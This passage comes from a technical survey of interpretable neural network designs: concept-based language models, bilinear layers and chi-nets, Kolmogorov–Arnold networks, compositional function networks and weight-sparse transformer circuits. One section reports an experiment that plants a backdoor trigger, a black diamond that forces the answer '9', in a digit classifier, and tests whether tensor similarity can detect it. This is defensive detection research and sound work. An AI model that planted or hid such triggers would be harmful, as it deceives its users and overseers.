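h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a sum of vectors for the labelled concepts, each multiplied by the concept's predicted probability. The second, u, is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model found during training, and ε is the remainder. The score of a candidate word is linear in h, so it splits into the same three parts. A user can therefore see exactly how much each concept contributed to the score.

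The equation would hold exactly even if the concepts were meaningless, because the model calculates ε by subtracting k and u from h. Barbiero's short reimplementation shows this, since its code subtracts the concept vectors from h and then adds them back. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the model could end up relying mostly on ε. To discourage this, they randomly drop parts of ε during training and add penalties that push information into the concepts. They report that models from larger training runs rely more on concepts and less on ε.

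The concept layer makes up 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues found that it reduced performance slightly, and that this reduction did not grow with scale across runs spanning three orders of magnitude of computing power. The finished model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

The evidence on corrections is mixed. Adebayo (2024), the company's chief executive, reports in the post *Interpretable Intelligence* (updated March 2026) that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs reduced those outputs from 80% to 29%. An outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), compared methods for correcting language models, including replacing Steerling-8B's concept values with chosen ones. It concluded that such methods could not correct the models' errors, even where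 the internal representations were nearly perfect.

Steerling-8B's concepts range from broad to narrow, but the readable part of the model has only one level. The model predicts both "politics" and "ranked-choice ballot counting" from the same hidden vector and adds their contributions once. Any composition that leads to either concept happens in the transformer layers below.

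## Deep models that can be written out as formulas

The transformer layers beneath Steerling-8B's concepts are as opaque as those of any other language model. Some researchers want to replace such layers with ones that stay easy to analyse when a network composes many of them. Polynomials are one candidate, because a polynomial of polynomials is another polynomial. Another is a formula built from functions of one variable, since a person can plot each function.

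Every neural network is already a formula, but the usual activation functions make it hard to work with. ReLU, the most familiar one, replaces negative values with zero. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, describes ReLU as a set of switches. Each switch is 1 if a unit's weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and the layer multiplies every weighted sum by its switch. In general, finding out which switches are on requires running the layer on an input, so the weights alone don't show how the layer builds its output features. Sharkey proposed a layer that multiplies each weighted sum by a second weighted sum instead of a switch.

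### Bilinear layers

This is called a bilinear layer, and its formula is

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where W and V are matrices of learned weights and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. With two inputs, one unit might compute

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂².

A table of pairwise interactions contains everything there is to know about this unit:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 2.5 |
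| x₂ | 2.5 | −2 |

The two cells for x₁ and x₂ each hold half of the coefficient 5. If a network adds several units to produce an output, the output's table is the sum of the units' tables. A model with one bilinear layer is therefore flat. It resembles an additive model with all pairwise terms, except that each pair contributes a simple product, whereas an additive model could use any function of the two inputs.

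A table for hundreds of inputs is too large to read. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, rewrite each output's table as a sum of squares:

output = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + ...

Each v is an eigenvector of the table, meaning a particular weighted sum of the inputs, and its eigenvalue λ determines how much it contributes. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and don't interact, so a reader can look at them one at a time. For example,

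x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

In a model trained on handwritten digits, each digit had 512 eigenvalues, but only a few were large. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors responded to the top horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two responded to the lower part. The negative eigenvectors were less intuitive, but generally responded to signs that the digit was not a 5, such as an upward curve where the top stroke should be. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Models of the same size learned similar features each time they were trained, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9 for the top eigenvector.

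Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to find a weakness without any test images. In a model trained without safeguards against overfitting, some eigenvectors gave large weights to pixels at the edge of the image that are almost always blank. The researchers used these weights to construct a pattern by hand. Adding it to the edge of an image often made the model misclassify the digit.

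They also applied the method to a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. The input and output features of its bilinear layers came from sparse autoencoders. One output feature was active on words such as "not" and "never" and raised the scores of positive words such as "good" and "safe". The layer computed it mainly by multiplying features for negation with features that would otherwise raise the scores of negative words. Neither kind of feature had much effect by itself, so the computation worked roughly like an AND gate.

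As in the x₁x₂ example, there is one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). A sentiment feature alone contributes about equally to both squares, so their contributions cancel. If a negation feature is also active, the positive square dominates. These two squares predict the strength of the output feature with a correlation of 0.66.

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit. In a broader test on three language models, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most output features, measured only on inputs where the feature was active. The result still depends on sparse autoencoders to supply the features, and those need data as well as weights. Eigenvectors are also perpendicular by construction, but the features a model uses may not be.

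The separate components could make a bilinear layer easier to edit. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, analyse how each component of the interaction table changes during training:

dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ).

Here cᵢ is the component's current strength, sᵢ is its target strength, and aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the two weight matrices already represent it. The equation for one component doesn't contain the strength of any other, so training could remove one component by setting its target to zero without disturbing the rest. The derivation covers a single layer and assumes that training starts from small weights and has direct access to the correct table. Nema and colleagues report that, on small algebraic tasks, bilinear networks could forget selected parts of what they had learned more cleanly than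 ReLU networks.

### Chi-nets

Stacking bilinear layers adds feature composition. If one layer computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, the next can multiply them to get x₁x₂x₃x₄. The polynomial's maximum degree doubles with each layer, reaching 2ᴸ after L layers. Three layers can compute the parity of eight inputs, each 1 or −1, with seven multiplications, although gradient descent would still have trouble finding those multiplications from the parity labels alone.

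In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) call such a stack a chi-net, from "Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable". They add a constant input of 1 to each layer, which lets a unit multiply a feature by 1 and pass it on unchanged. The polynomial for a three-layer network can therefore include terms of lower degree, whereas every term would have degree eight without the constant.

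The full polynomial is exact but too long to read. The three-layer network that Dooms and colleagues studied has 256 values in each hidden layer and about 400,000 weights in its bilinear layers. A general polynomial of degree eight in 256 variables has about 500 trillion coefficients for each output when multiplied out. As with the parity rules, expanding the formula removes the reuse of intermediate features.

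Dooms and colleagues therefore simplify the layers without multiplying them out. They use the fact that a chi-net's hidden axes are arbitrary. A layer that outputs h₁ and h₂ could output (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 instead, and the next layer could compensate, so the predictions would stay the same. A ReLU network doesn't allow this, because ReLU acts on each axis separately. The procedure chooses the most useful axes in three steps:

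1. **Orthogonalisation.** Starting from the input, it splits each layer into a part that preserves lengths and a remainder, and moves the remainder into the next layer. This makes sizes in different layers comparable.
2. **Diagonalisation.** Starting from the output, it works out how much each direction in a hidden layer contributes to the whole polynomial, and rotates the axes to match the most important directions.
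3. **Truncation.** It removes the directions that contribute least.

The user can set a limit on the relative error in the polynomial's coefficients, but this doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy on real images. The running time is proportional to the number of layers and to the fourth power of their width, so a network twice as wide takes 16 times as long.

Dooms and colleagues tested chi-nets on greyscale photographs of house-number digits (SVHN). The table shows test accuracy:

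| Hidden layers | Chi-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A linear model reached only 23% accuracy. At each depth, the chi-net was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the ReLU network, and it needed four layers to match a two-layer ReLU network. In the three-layer chi-net, truncation removed about 70% of the hidden dimensions with no loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss.

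This required analysing the layers together. When Dooms and colleagues applied a standard decomposition to each layer separately, the effective number of dimensions at four points in the network was between 83 and 229. With their own procedure, it was between 2.1 and 13.3. Many directions that look important within one layer hardly affect the final output.

### How much composition did the chi-net learn?

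After the rotation, the first two layers of the three-layer model were almost linear. Interactions with the constant 1 made up about 90% of each layer's interaction tables, measured by the size of the coefficients. Multiplying a feature by 1 doesn't combine it with another feature, so these layers mostly computed weighted sums. Most of the multiplication happened in the third layer.

The model is therefore approximately a single bilinear layer applied to weighted sums of pixels, which would be a flat model. To interpret it, Dooms and colleagues took the most important eigenvector for each digit in the top layer and traced it back to the pixels as if the lower layers were fully linear. The resulting pictures were recognisable digits, which is evidence that the model is readable but also that it has little hierarchy.

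The remaining 10% might still matter. The three-layer model was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the one-layer model, and the size of a coefficient doesn't show how large its product becomes on real photographs. A more direct test would be to remove the multiplications from the lower layers and measure the accuracy again. The task may also need little composition. One bilinear layer was about 61 points more accurate than the linear model, and three more layers added only 2.7 points. The ReLU networks gained 2.3 points from the same increase in depth.

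A network's depth is therefore a poor guide to the number of steps in its computation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) also make this general point in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. Dooms and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and expect networks with more complex interactions across layers to be harder to interpret.

### Bilinear language models

Bilinear layers closely resemble the SwiGLU layers in many current language models. SwiGLU layers also multiply two weighted sums, but first pass one of them through a smooth activation function. In Noam Shazeer's 2020 comparison, bilinear layers in a small language model outperformed ReLU layers and did slightly worse than SwiGLU. In *Weight-Based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) fine-tuned an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, into a bilinear version.

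Using bilinear layers instead of SwiGLU seems to reduce performance only slightly, though the amount varies by task. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) trained small models with several kinds of layer. On handwritten digits, the bilinear and SwiGLU models both reached 97.8% accuracy. On pictures of clothing, the bilinear model reached 84.6% and the SwiGLU model 86.8%. On simple stories, their losses were almost identical, at 1.907 and 1.904.

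To close the gap, Abohwo and Mosen add an activation function that is nearly linear for very small and very large values. It raised accuracy on clothing to 86.2%, and the most important eigenvectors stayed very similar to those of a bilinear model. But the layer is no longer exactly a polynomial, so its eigenvectors only approximately describe what it computes.

A transformer also contains attention, which determines how much information each token takes from earlier ones. Ordinary attention turns scores into proportions with a function called softmax, which isn't a polynomial. Bilinear attention instead calculates two sets of scores and multiplies them. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each, combining either kind of attention with either bilinear or SwiGLU layers. The polynomial version,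 which used bilinear attention and bilinear layers, needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss. Nearly all of this increase came from the change in attention rather than the switch from SwiGLU to bilinear layers.

Riggs gives a wider personal estimate, from 15% worse to 10% better than the standard design. The models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters, and part of their attention used a normalisation step that isn't a polynomial. Smaller models did much worse with the polynomial design, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for ordinary attention at that size. There is still no good evidence on how the design performs at the scale of leading language models.

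### Using a formula that nobody can read

Even when a polynomial is too long to write out, a computer can calculate some of its properties exactly. These calculations use a tensor, a table of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. A bilinear layer has a three-dimensional tensor, with one interaction table for each output. A stack of layers defines a much larger tensor, which algorithms can process one layer at a time.

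*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare whole models. Its measure, tensor similarity, is a version of cosine similarity between the tensors of two networks. It equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function, up to a positive scale factor, though their weights may look completely different. Calculating it requires no test data.

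They tried it on a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a specific trigger sets off. They trained a classifier of house-number digits to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images remained at 81%. The table shows how clearly each measure separated versions of the model saved before and after the backdoor was introduced:

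| What the measure compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensors of the whole models | 0.24 |
| Tensors for the output "9" only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without this knowledge and identified which output had changed, but it did not reveal the diamond or the features that recognise it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do more to show how to detect changes than how to trace them to particular components. The measure is also equivalent to comparing outputs on random noise, so it may give weight to differences that never matter for real images.

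They also compared 101 saved versions of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention. Tensor similarity divided its training into distinct phases, whereas other measures mostly separated only the earliest versions from the rest. The phases show when the function changed, but finding out what the model had learned in each one would take further analysis.

Related work applies tensors to networks that aren't polynomials. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which represents an entire ordinary transformer as one linear operation. That operation is different for each input, so TensorLens explains one prediction at a time and doesn't give a single formula for the model. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes a polynomial alternative to the sparse autoencoder. This alternative can represent features that form curved surfaces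 instead of straight directions. *CP-MLPs* (2026) puts bilinear, SwiGLU and several other layers into a common tensor notation, making it easier to see what they share. The survey lists interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods in language models.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Polynomials allow exact calculations, but most people would find a polynomial of degree eight hard to interpret. Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) in 2024 to produce formulas closer to those in a textbook. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies a value by a weight, and each unit applies a fixed activation function. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve, and each node adds up what it receives.

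The name refers to a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. It shows that sums and continuous functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region. But the one-variable functions in the theorem can be extremely jagged, which would make them hard to learn and useless to a reader. KANs use smooth curves and allow any number of layers, in the hope that functions that arise in practice have a smoother such representation.

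A KAN with one layer is an additive model. Adding a layer lets it represent, for example,

f(x, y) = exp(sin(x) + y²).

One connection applies the sine function to x, and another squares y. A node adds the results, and a third connection applies the exponential function to the sum. If x = 1 and y = 0.5, the first two connections give about 0.84 and 0.25, their sum is about 1.09, and the output is about 2.98.

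To learn this formula from examples, a user has to start with a larger network, because the right structure is unknown. With five nodes in the middle, a two-input KAN has 15 curves: ten from the inputs to the nodes and five from the nodes to the output. The procedure then has three stages:

1. **Training with a penalty.** The penalty favours flat curves, so that ideally only the three useful curves remain active.
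2. **Pruning.** The user removes the nodes whose curves have little effect.
3. **Replacement by symbols.** The user compares each remaining curve with a list of familiar functions. If one curve looks like a sine, the software fits a·sin(bx + c) + d to it, and further training adjusts the four numbers.

The example is an additive model with one extra curve applied to the sum, which people can fit without a deep network. A formula such as exp(sin(x² + y²) + z) makes better use of the layers. One node computes x² + y², the squared distance from the origin, and later layers use it as an intermediate concept that a person could recognise and name.

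KANs don't always find the form that a person would choose. They have no multiplication step, so a KAN has to build even xy from curves and sums:

xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²).

If x and y are always positive, exp(log x + log y) works just as well. A reader might not recognise either version as a simple product, and different training runs could produce different ones.

The choice of symbols can also be uncertain. Between −1 and 1, sin(x) and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.01, so noisy data from that range can't show which is right. But at x = 3, the sine is 0.14 and the cubic is −1.5. A formula can therefore fit every training example, look like a law of nature and fail badly outside the range of the data.

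### How accurate and readable are KANs?

KANs did well in early comparisons. *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) reports that they were consistently more accurate than ordinary networks, by up to several percentage points, with a similar number of parameters. But they used more computing operations. Each curve is a spline, a series of short polynomial pieces joined smoothly, and evaluating it takes more work than multiplying by a weight. A curve with five cubic pieces has eight coefficients. According to *Kolmogorov-Arnold Fourier Networks* (2025), the amount of computation increases with the number of pieces and their degree.

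Comparing two networks can be misleading when one needs far more computation than the other. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) cites an ordinary network that needs about 1.63 million operations and a KAN that needs more than 52.9 million. In another 2024 study, Runpeng Yu and colleagues matched the two types of network by number of parameters or operations. Ordinary networks generally did better on images, text, audio and tables, and KANs had an advantage only in fitting symbolic formulas. Ordinary networks given spline activation functions matched or beat KANs on formulas too, so the splines seem to have been responsible for that advantage.

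Later KANs are faster. *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes a variant that stores its functions in lookup tables. It imitated a randomly generated network as accurately as an ordinary network did, using up to six times fewer operations. However, its building blocks are functions of several inputs, so it lacks the one-variable curves that were supposed to make KANs readable.

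On real data, a KAN's formula can remain long even after pruning. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) introduces a method that selects symbolic terms during training instead of afterwards. It reports how many connections typically remained active on several standard regression datasets:

| Dataset | Inputs | Middle nodes | Connections | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 5 | 5 | 30 | 26 |
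| Concrete strength | 13 | 32 | 448 | 61 |
| Power plant output | 4 | 5 | 25 | 16 |

The method removed most of the connections in the concrete model, but the remaining 61 curves are still a lot to read. An additive model without interactions would have 13. For airfoil noise, the model has 26 curves and an additive model would have five.

The second layer is also harder to read than the first. A curve in the first layer shows how one input, such as air speed, affects a middle node. A curve in the second layer has a sum of several such effects on its horizontal axis, and this sum usually has no name or unit. To see how a rise in air speed changes the output, a reader has to trace its effect through up to five nodes, and the answer depends on the other inputs. This difficulty comes from representing interactions. It may be an acceptable trade-off if the middle nodes correspond to known quantities,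 as x² + y² does, but neither the sparsity penalty nor the list of symbols ensures that they will.

### Compositional Function Networks

Another option is to give a network a library of familiar functions from the start. In *Compositional Function Networks*, Li builds models from parts such as straight lines, polynomials, sine waves and Gaussians (bell-shaped functions that peak at a centre). The parts can run one after another, side by side, or in a conditional layer, where some functions set how much weight the others get. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of all the parts together.

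If the designer chooses the right parts, the learned parameters can be easy to interpret. One model learned the motion of an oscillating object from noisy data, estimating an amplitude of 1.9988 and a frequency of 1.4999, where the true values were 2 and 1.5. But the designer had already supplied the form of the law by building the model from a single sine function, so training only had to find three numbers.

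In a harder example, the target function behaved differently in each of four rings around a central point. Li gave the model the distance from the centre as a feature, a separate function for each ring and a conditional layer to switch between them. The model learned roughly where each ring began and which function applied there. This is feature composition, but Li designed most of the hierarchy by hand and leaves automatic search for suitable structures to future work.

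The tests on tabular data are encouraging but small. On a breast cancer dataset, the network averaged 98.7% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for an explainable boosting machine. The test set had only 114 patients, so the difference amounts to one or two patients. On a diabetes dataset, the better of two implementations of the network had almost the same error as the boosting machine.

The networks in these benchmarks also had an ordinary hidden layer of 64 ReLU units between the familiar functions and the output, with the same switches that Sharkey wanted to avoid. A separate model for the breast cancer data left out this layer and added up the outputs of the chosen functions. It reached 99.1%, so the opaque layer doesn't seem to have been necessary, at least for this dataset.

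The most striking result is 96.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Li reports three versions:

| Version | Main features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CFN-Conv | Layers of learned image filters | 85.11% |
| DeepCFN | The same kind of filters, arranged as in a ResNet | 93.79% |
| Hybrid DeepCFN | A wider network with several additional techniques | 96.24% |

The hybrid version is based on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. It has 1.5 times the usual number of channels, batch normalisation to stabilise training, and squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale each channel based on the whole image. Its training uses techniques such as Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

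The hybrid is 2.45 percentage points more accurate than DeepCFN, but the two differ in many ways, and Li doesn't test the changes separately. The squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which make the network harder to interpret, may have helped. Mixup and the new training schedule, which add no components to the finished model, may have helped too. The results therefore can't show how much any opaque component contributed to accuracy.

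All three versions, including the first, depend on learned image filters. These filters are the main opaque component, and they are the same operation that makes ordinary image networks hard to interpret. DeepCFN's accuracy matches what Li gives as typical for a ResNet, as expected given their nearly identical structure. Li acknowledges that the image models have no transparent formula from input to output, but argues that their parts and overall structure are still interpretable.

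That claim is weak for the filters. A single filter layer near the start of a standard ResNet-18 has 36,864 learned weights. Listing the layer as a library function shows the type of operation, but not what the filters detect.

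## Deep networks with very few connections

A ResNet's filters are hard to read partly because nearly all their weights are nonzero, so each filter combines every channel of the layer below. A feature with only a few connections would be much easier to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), keeping the deep architecture but forcing almost all of its weights to zero.

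Training still has to find the features, but each feature can draw on only a few others. This restriction also discourages superposition, because a network needs many connections to spread one concept over many units.

### Training with most weights at zero

The models are small transformers trained on Python code. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called residual channels, usually 2,048 in these models. Each attention or MLP layer reads from the channels and adds its results back to them. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron connects to every channel.

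To remove most of these connections, Gao and colleagues add a step to normal training:

1. Update all the weights by gradient descent, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, gradually lowering the number of weights to keep.

Training starts with every weight available and usually reaches the final number of nonzero weights halfway through. A weight that has dropped to zero can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at various points in each layer.

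### Finding the circuit for one task

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read all at once, so Gao and colleagues look for the part that performs a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing some code. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning procedure gives every node a switch and leaves the model's weights alone. When a switch is off, the node's activity stays fixed at its average over the training data. Gradient descent then sets the switches to minimise

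task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept),

where λ controls how strongly the procedure favours small circuits. A switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the procedure uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task with every other node fixed at its average. It is necessary if fixing only the circuit's nodes at their averages ruins performance. The circuits passed both tests.

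At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Part of this difference comes from counting edges, because a dense model has a nonzero weight wherever two nodes can connect. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), an independent replication on simple stories, counted nodes instead. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of them did, and by a smaller margin.

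### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. If the code so far is `print("hello`, the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. The tokeniser treats the bracket and the opening quotation mark as one token.

In the first MLP layer, two neurons turn this token into two intermediate features:

- **Quote detector.** This is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark.
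- **Quote type.** This is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one.

An attention head in a later layer combines the quote detector with the quote type. An attention head computes a key and a value for each token so far, and a query for the current token. Each token's share of attention grows with the product of its key and the query, and the head outputs the average of the values, weighted by these shares. In this circuit, the quote detector supplies the key, the quote type supplies the value, and the query is roughly constant.

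In a made-up example, the query is 1, and the keys are 5 for the opening quotation mark and 0 for each of four other tokens. The quotation mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97%, of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are 0, the output is about 0.97 or −0.97. The model predicts `")` if the output is positive and `')` if it is negative.

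A person can follow how this circuit composes features. Both intermediate features have a clear meaning in this task, although nobody labelled them. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes have exactly one meaning across the whole training set.

A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested, to decide between `]` and `]]`. One feature detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages it over all the tokens so far. A later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists,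 and it did. It also failed when a comment contained unmatched brackets. Even dense models of similar ability failed on the long lists.

A third circuit determines whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again later, a second head uses the copied name to find that token and retrieve the type. This explanation is less complete than the one for strings, and OpenAI describes its accounts of such circuits as partial, though they help predict the model's behaviour.

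Gao and colleagues chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and components left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. Without a task to narrow the search, a reader would have trouble finding the four edges that matter.

### Capability, size and cost

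For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Larger models have a better trade-off. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. A wider model has more places to put those weights and fewer of them per neuron.

Longer training didn't have the same double benefit. It improved the predictions, but generally made the circuits larger.

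The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit this pattern. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its units for dense matrices but only about 60 trillion on its other units. Training also requires computation for the zero weights, because the algorithm has to calculate an update for every weight before it can select which ones to keep.

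Better software could narrow the efficiency gap between sparse and dense models, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to close it. They also say that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains a challenge. A year later, in November 2026, Barez and colleagues described this limit in the same terms.

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained larger sparse models with about 416 million parameters, 25% to 90% of which were zero. These models only had to choose the next step in short, artificial logic proofs, so they don't show that a general language model of that size would be readable.

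They do provide some evidence about composition. One basic task is to prove "p and q" from p and q, and a combined task is to prove "(p and q) or r". After reinforcement learning on the combined tasks, the sparse models' circuits for those tasks included components missing from the circuits for the basic steps. Disabling these components lowered accuracy on the combined tasks but left accuracy on the basic ones mostly intact, which suggests that they help combine the steps.

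### When a small circuit is misleading

Drori found that a circuit can be small, readable and accurate without showing how the full model works. One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", required about ten nodes.

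Some nodes also changed their function when the rest of the model was removed. One node detected questions in the pruned circuit, although its activity in the full model didn't distinguish questions from statements. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the name in a sentence spread its attention evenly over every word. This still worked because the only values left in the circuit came from features that respond to names.

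The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name, or by a shortcut, choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The full model wasn't relying on the shortcut, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and Drori found that many of these produced circuits that used the shortcut.

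These results are about pruning and don't show that sparse training itself fails. Drori also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task took about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues used averages and checked that their circuits were necessary, but acknowledge that they would not pass the strictest tests, such as replacing a node that supposedly doesn't matter with its value from any other input.

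The failure on long lists is stronger evidence than a low task loss because the circuit correctly predicted a mistake that the unpruned model makes on new inputs.

### What a single weight does

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether one short description covers a weight's effect on all kinds of text. They set the weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a condition that described those places. For one weight, the condition was that the current token is "import" or "from".

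To test a condition, they turn the weight on only where the condition holds and calculate

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only there − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off − normal loss).

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.0010. If turning the weight on only where the condition holds brings the loss down to 2.0001, the recovery is 90%. A second test does the reverse, turning the weight on everywhere except those places. A condition passes if the first test recovers at least 75% of the effect and the second at most 25%. It must also hold in no more than half of the text, since a condition that is almost always true would recover nearly everything.

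The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights in the MLP layers that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten new samples of text:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's story model, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's story model, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

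Sparse training helps, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still lack a reliable description. The share with a reliable description is higher among the weights with the largest effects, at about a quarter in the sparse models. The exact percentages depend on which language model writes the conditions. Before the stricter check, switching the language model changed the results by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

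The conditions are short Python functions that mostly look at one token or its neighbours, so they can't capture, for example, a weight that matters only when a sentence is about a person. They also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. They can still show how a feature is built. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

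### Linking sparse models to dense ones

In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that having to train a new model is a downside the team accepted to get clean circuits. Most people who want to understand a language model already have a dense one.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model as a readable counterpart to an existing dense model. They connected the two with bridges, one before each attention or MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. Training penalises translation errors. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other.

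In one experiment, the researchers gave the dense model code with an open double quotation mark. They then set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single mark and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, showed a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models and hand-picked channels. The results show that the dense model represents something similar to the sparse feature, but not that it computes that feature in the same way.

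Other evidence on whether sparse and dense models share circuits is mixed. Sheng and Fu compared dense models with separately trained ones in which 75% of the weights were zero. The groups of connections in their circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The circuits seemed to share many attention heads, but much of this overlap disappeared when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally important heads at random.

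A cheaper option is to rewrite the dense model's own weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB.

If four inputs contribute equally to each of four outputs, for example, W has 16 nonzero weights. A single unit between them that adds the inputs and passes the sum to every output needs only eight. The method looks for such units throughout the matrix, with a limit on the total number of nonzero weights, and tries to keep the layer's outputs close to the original on sample text.

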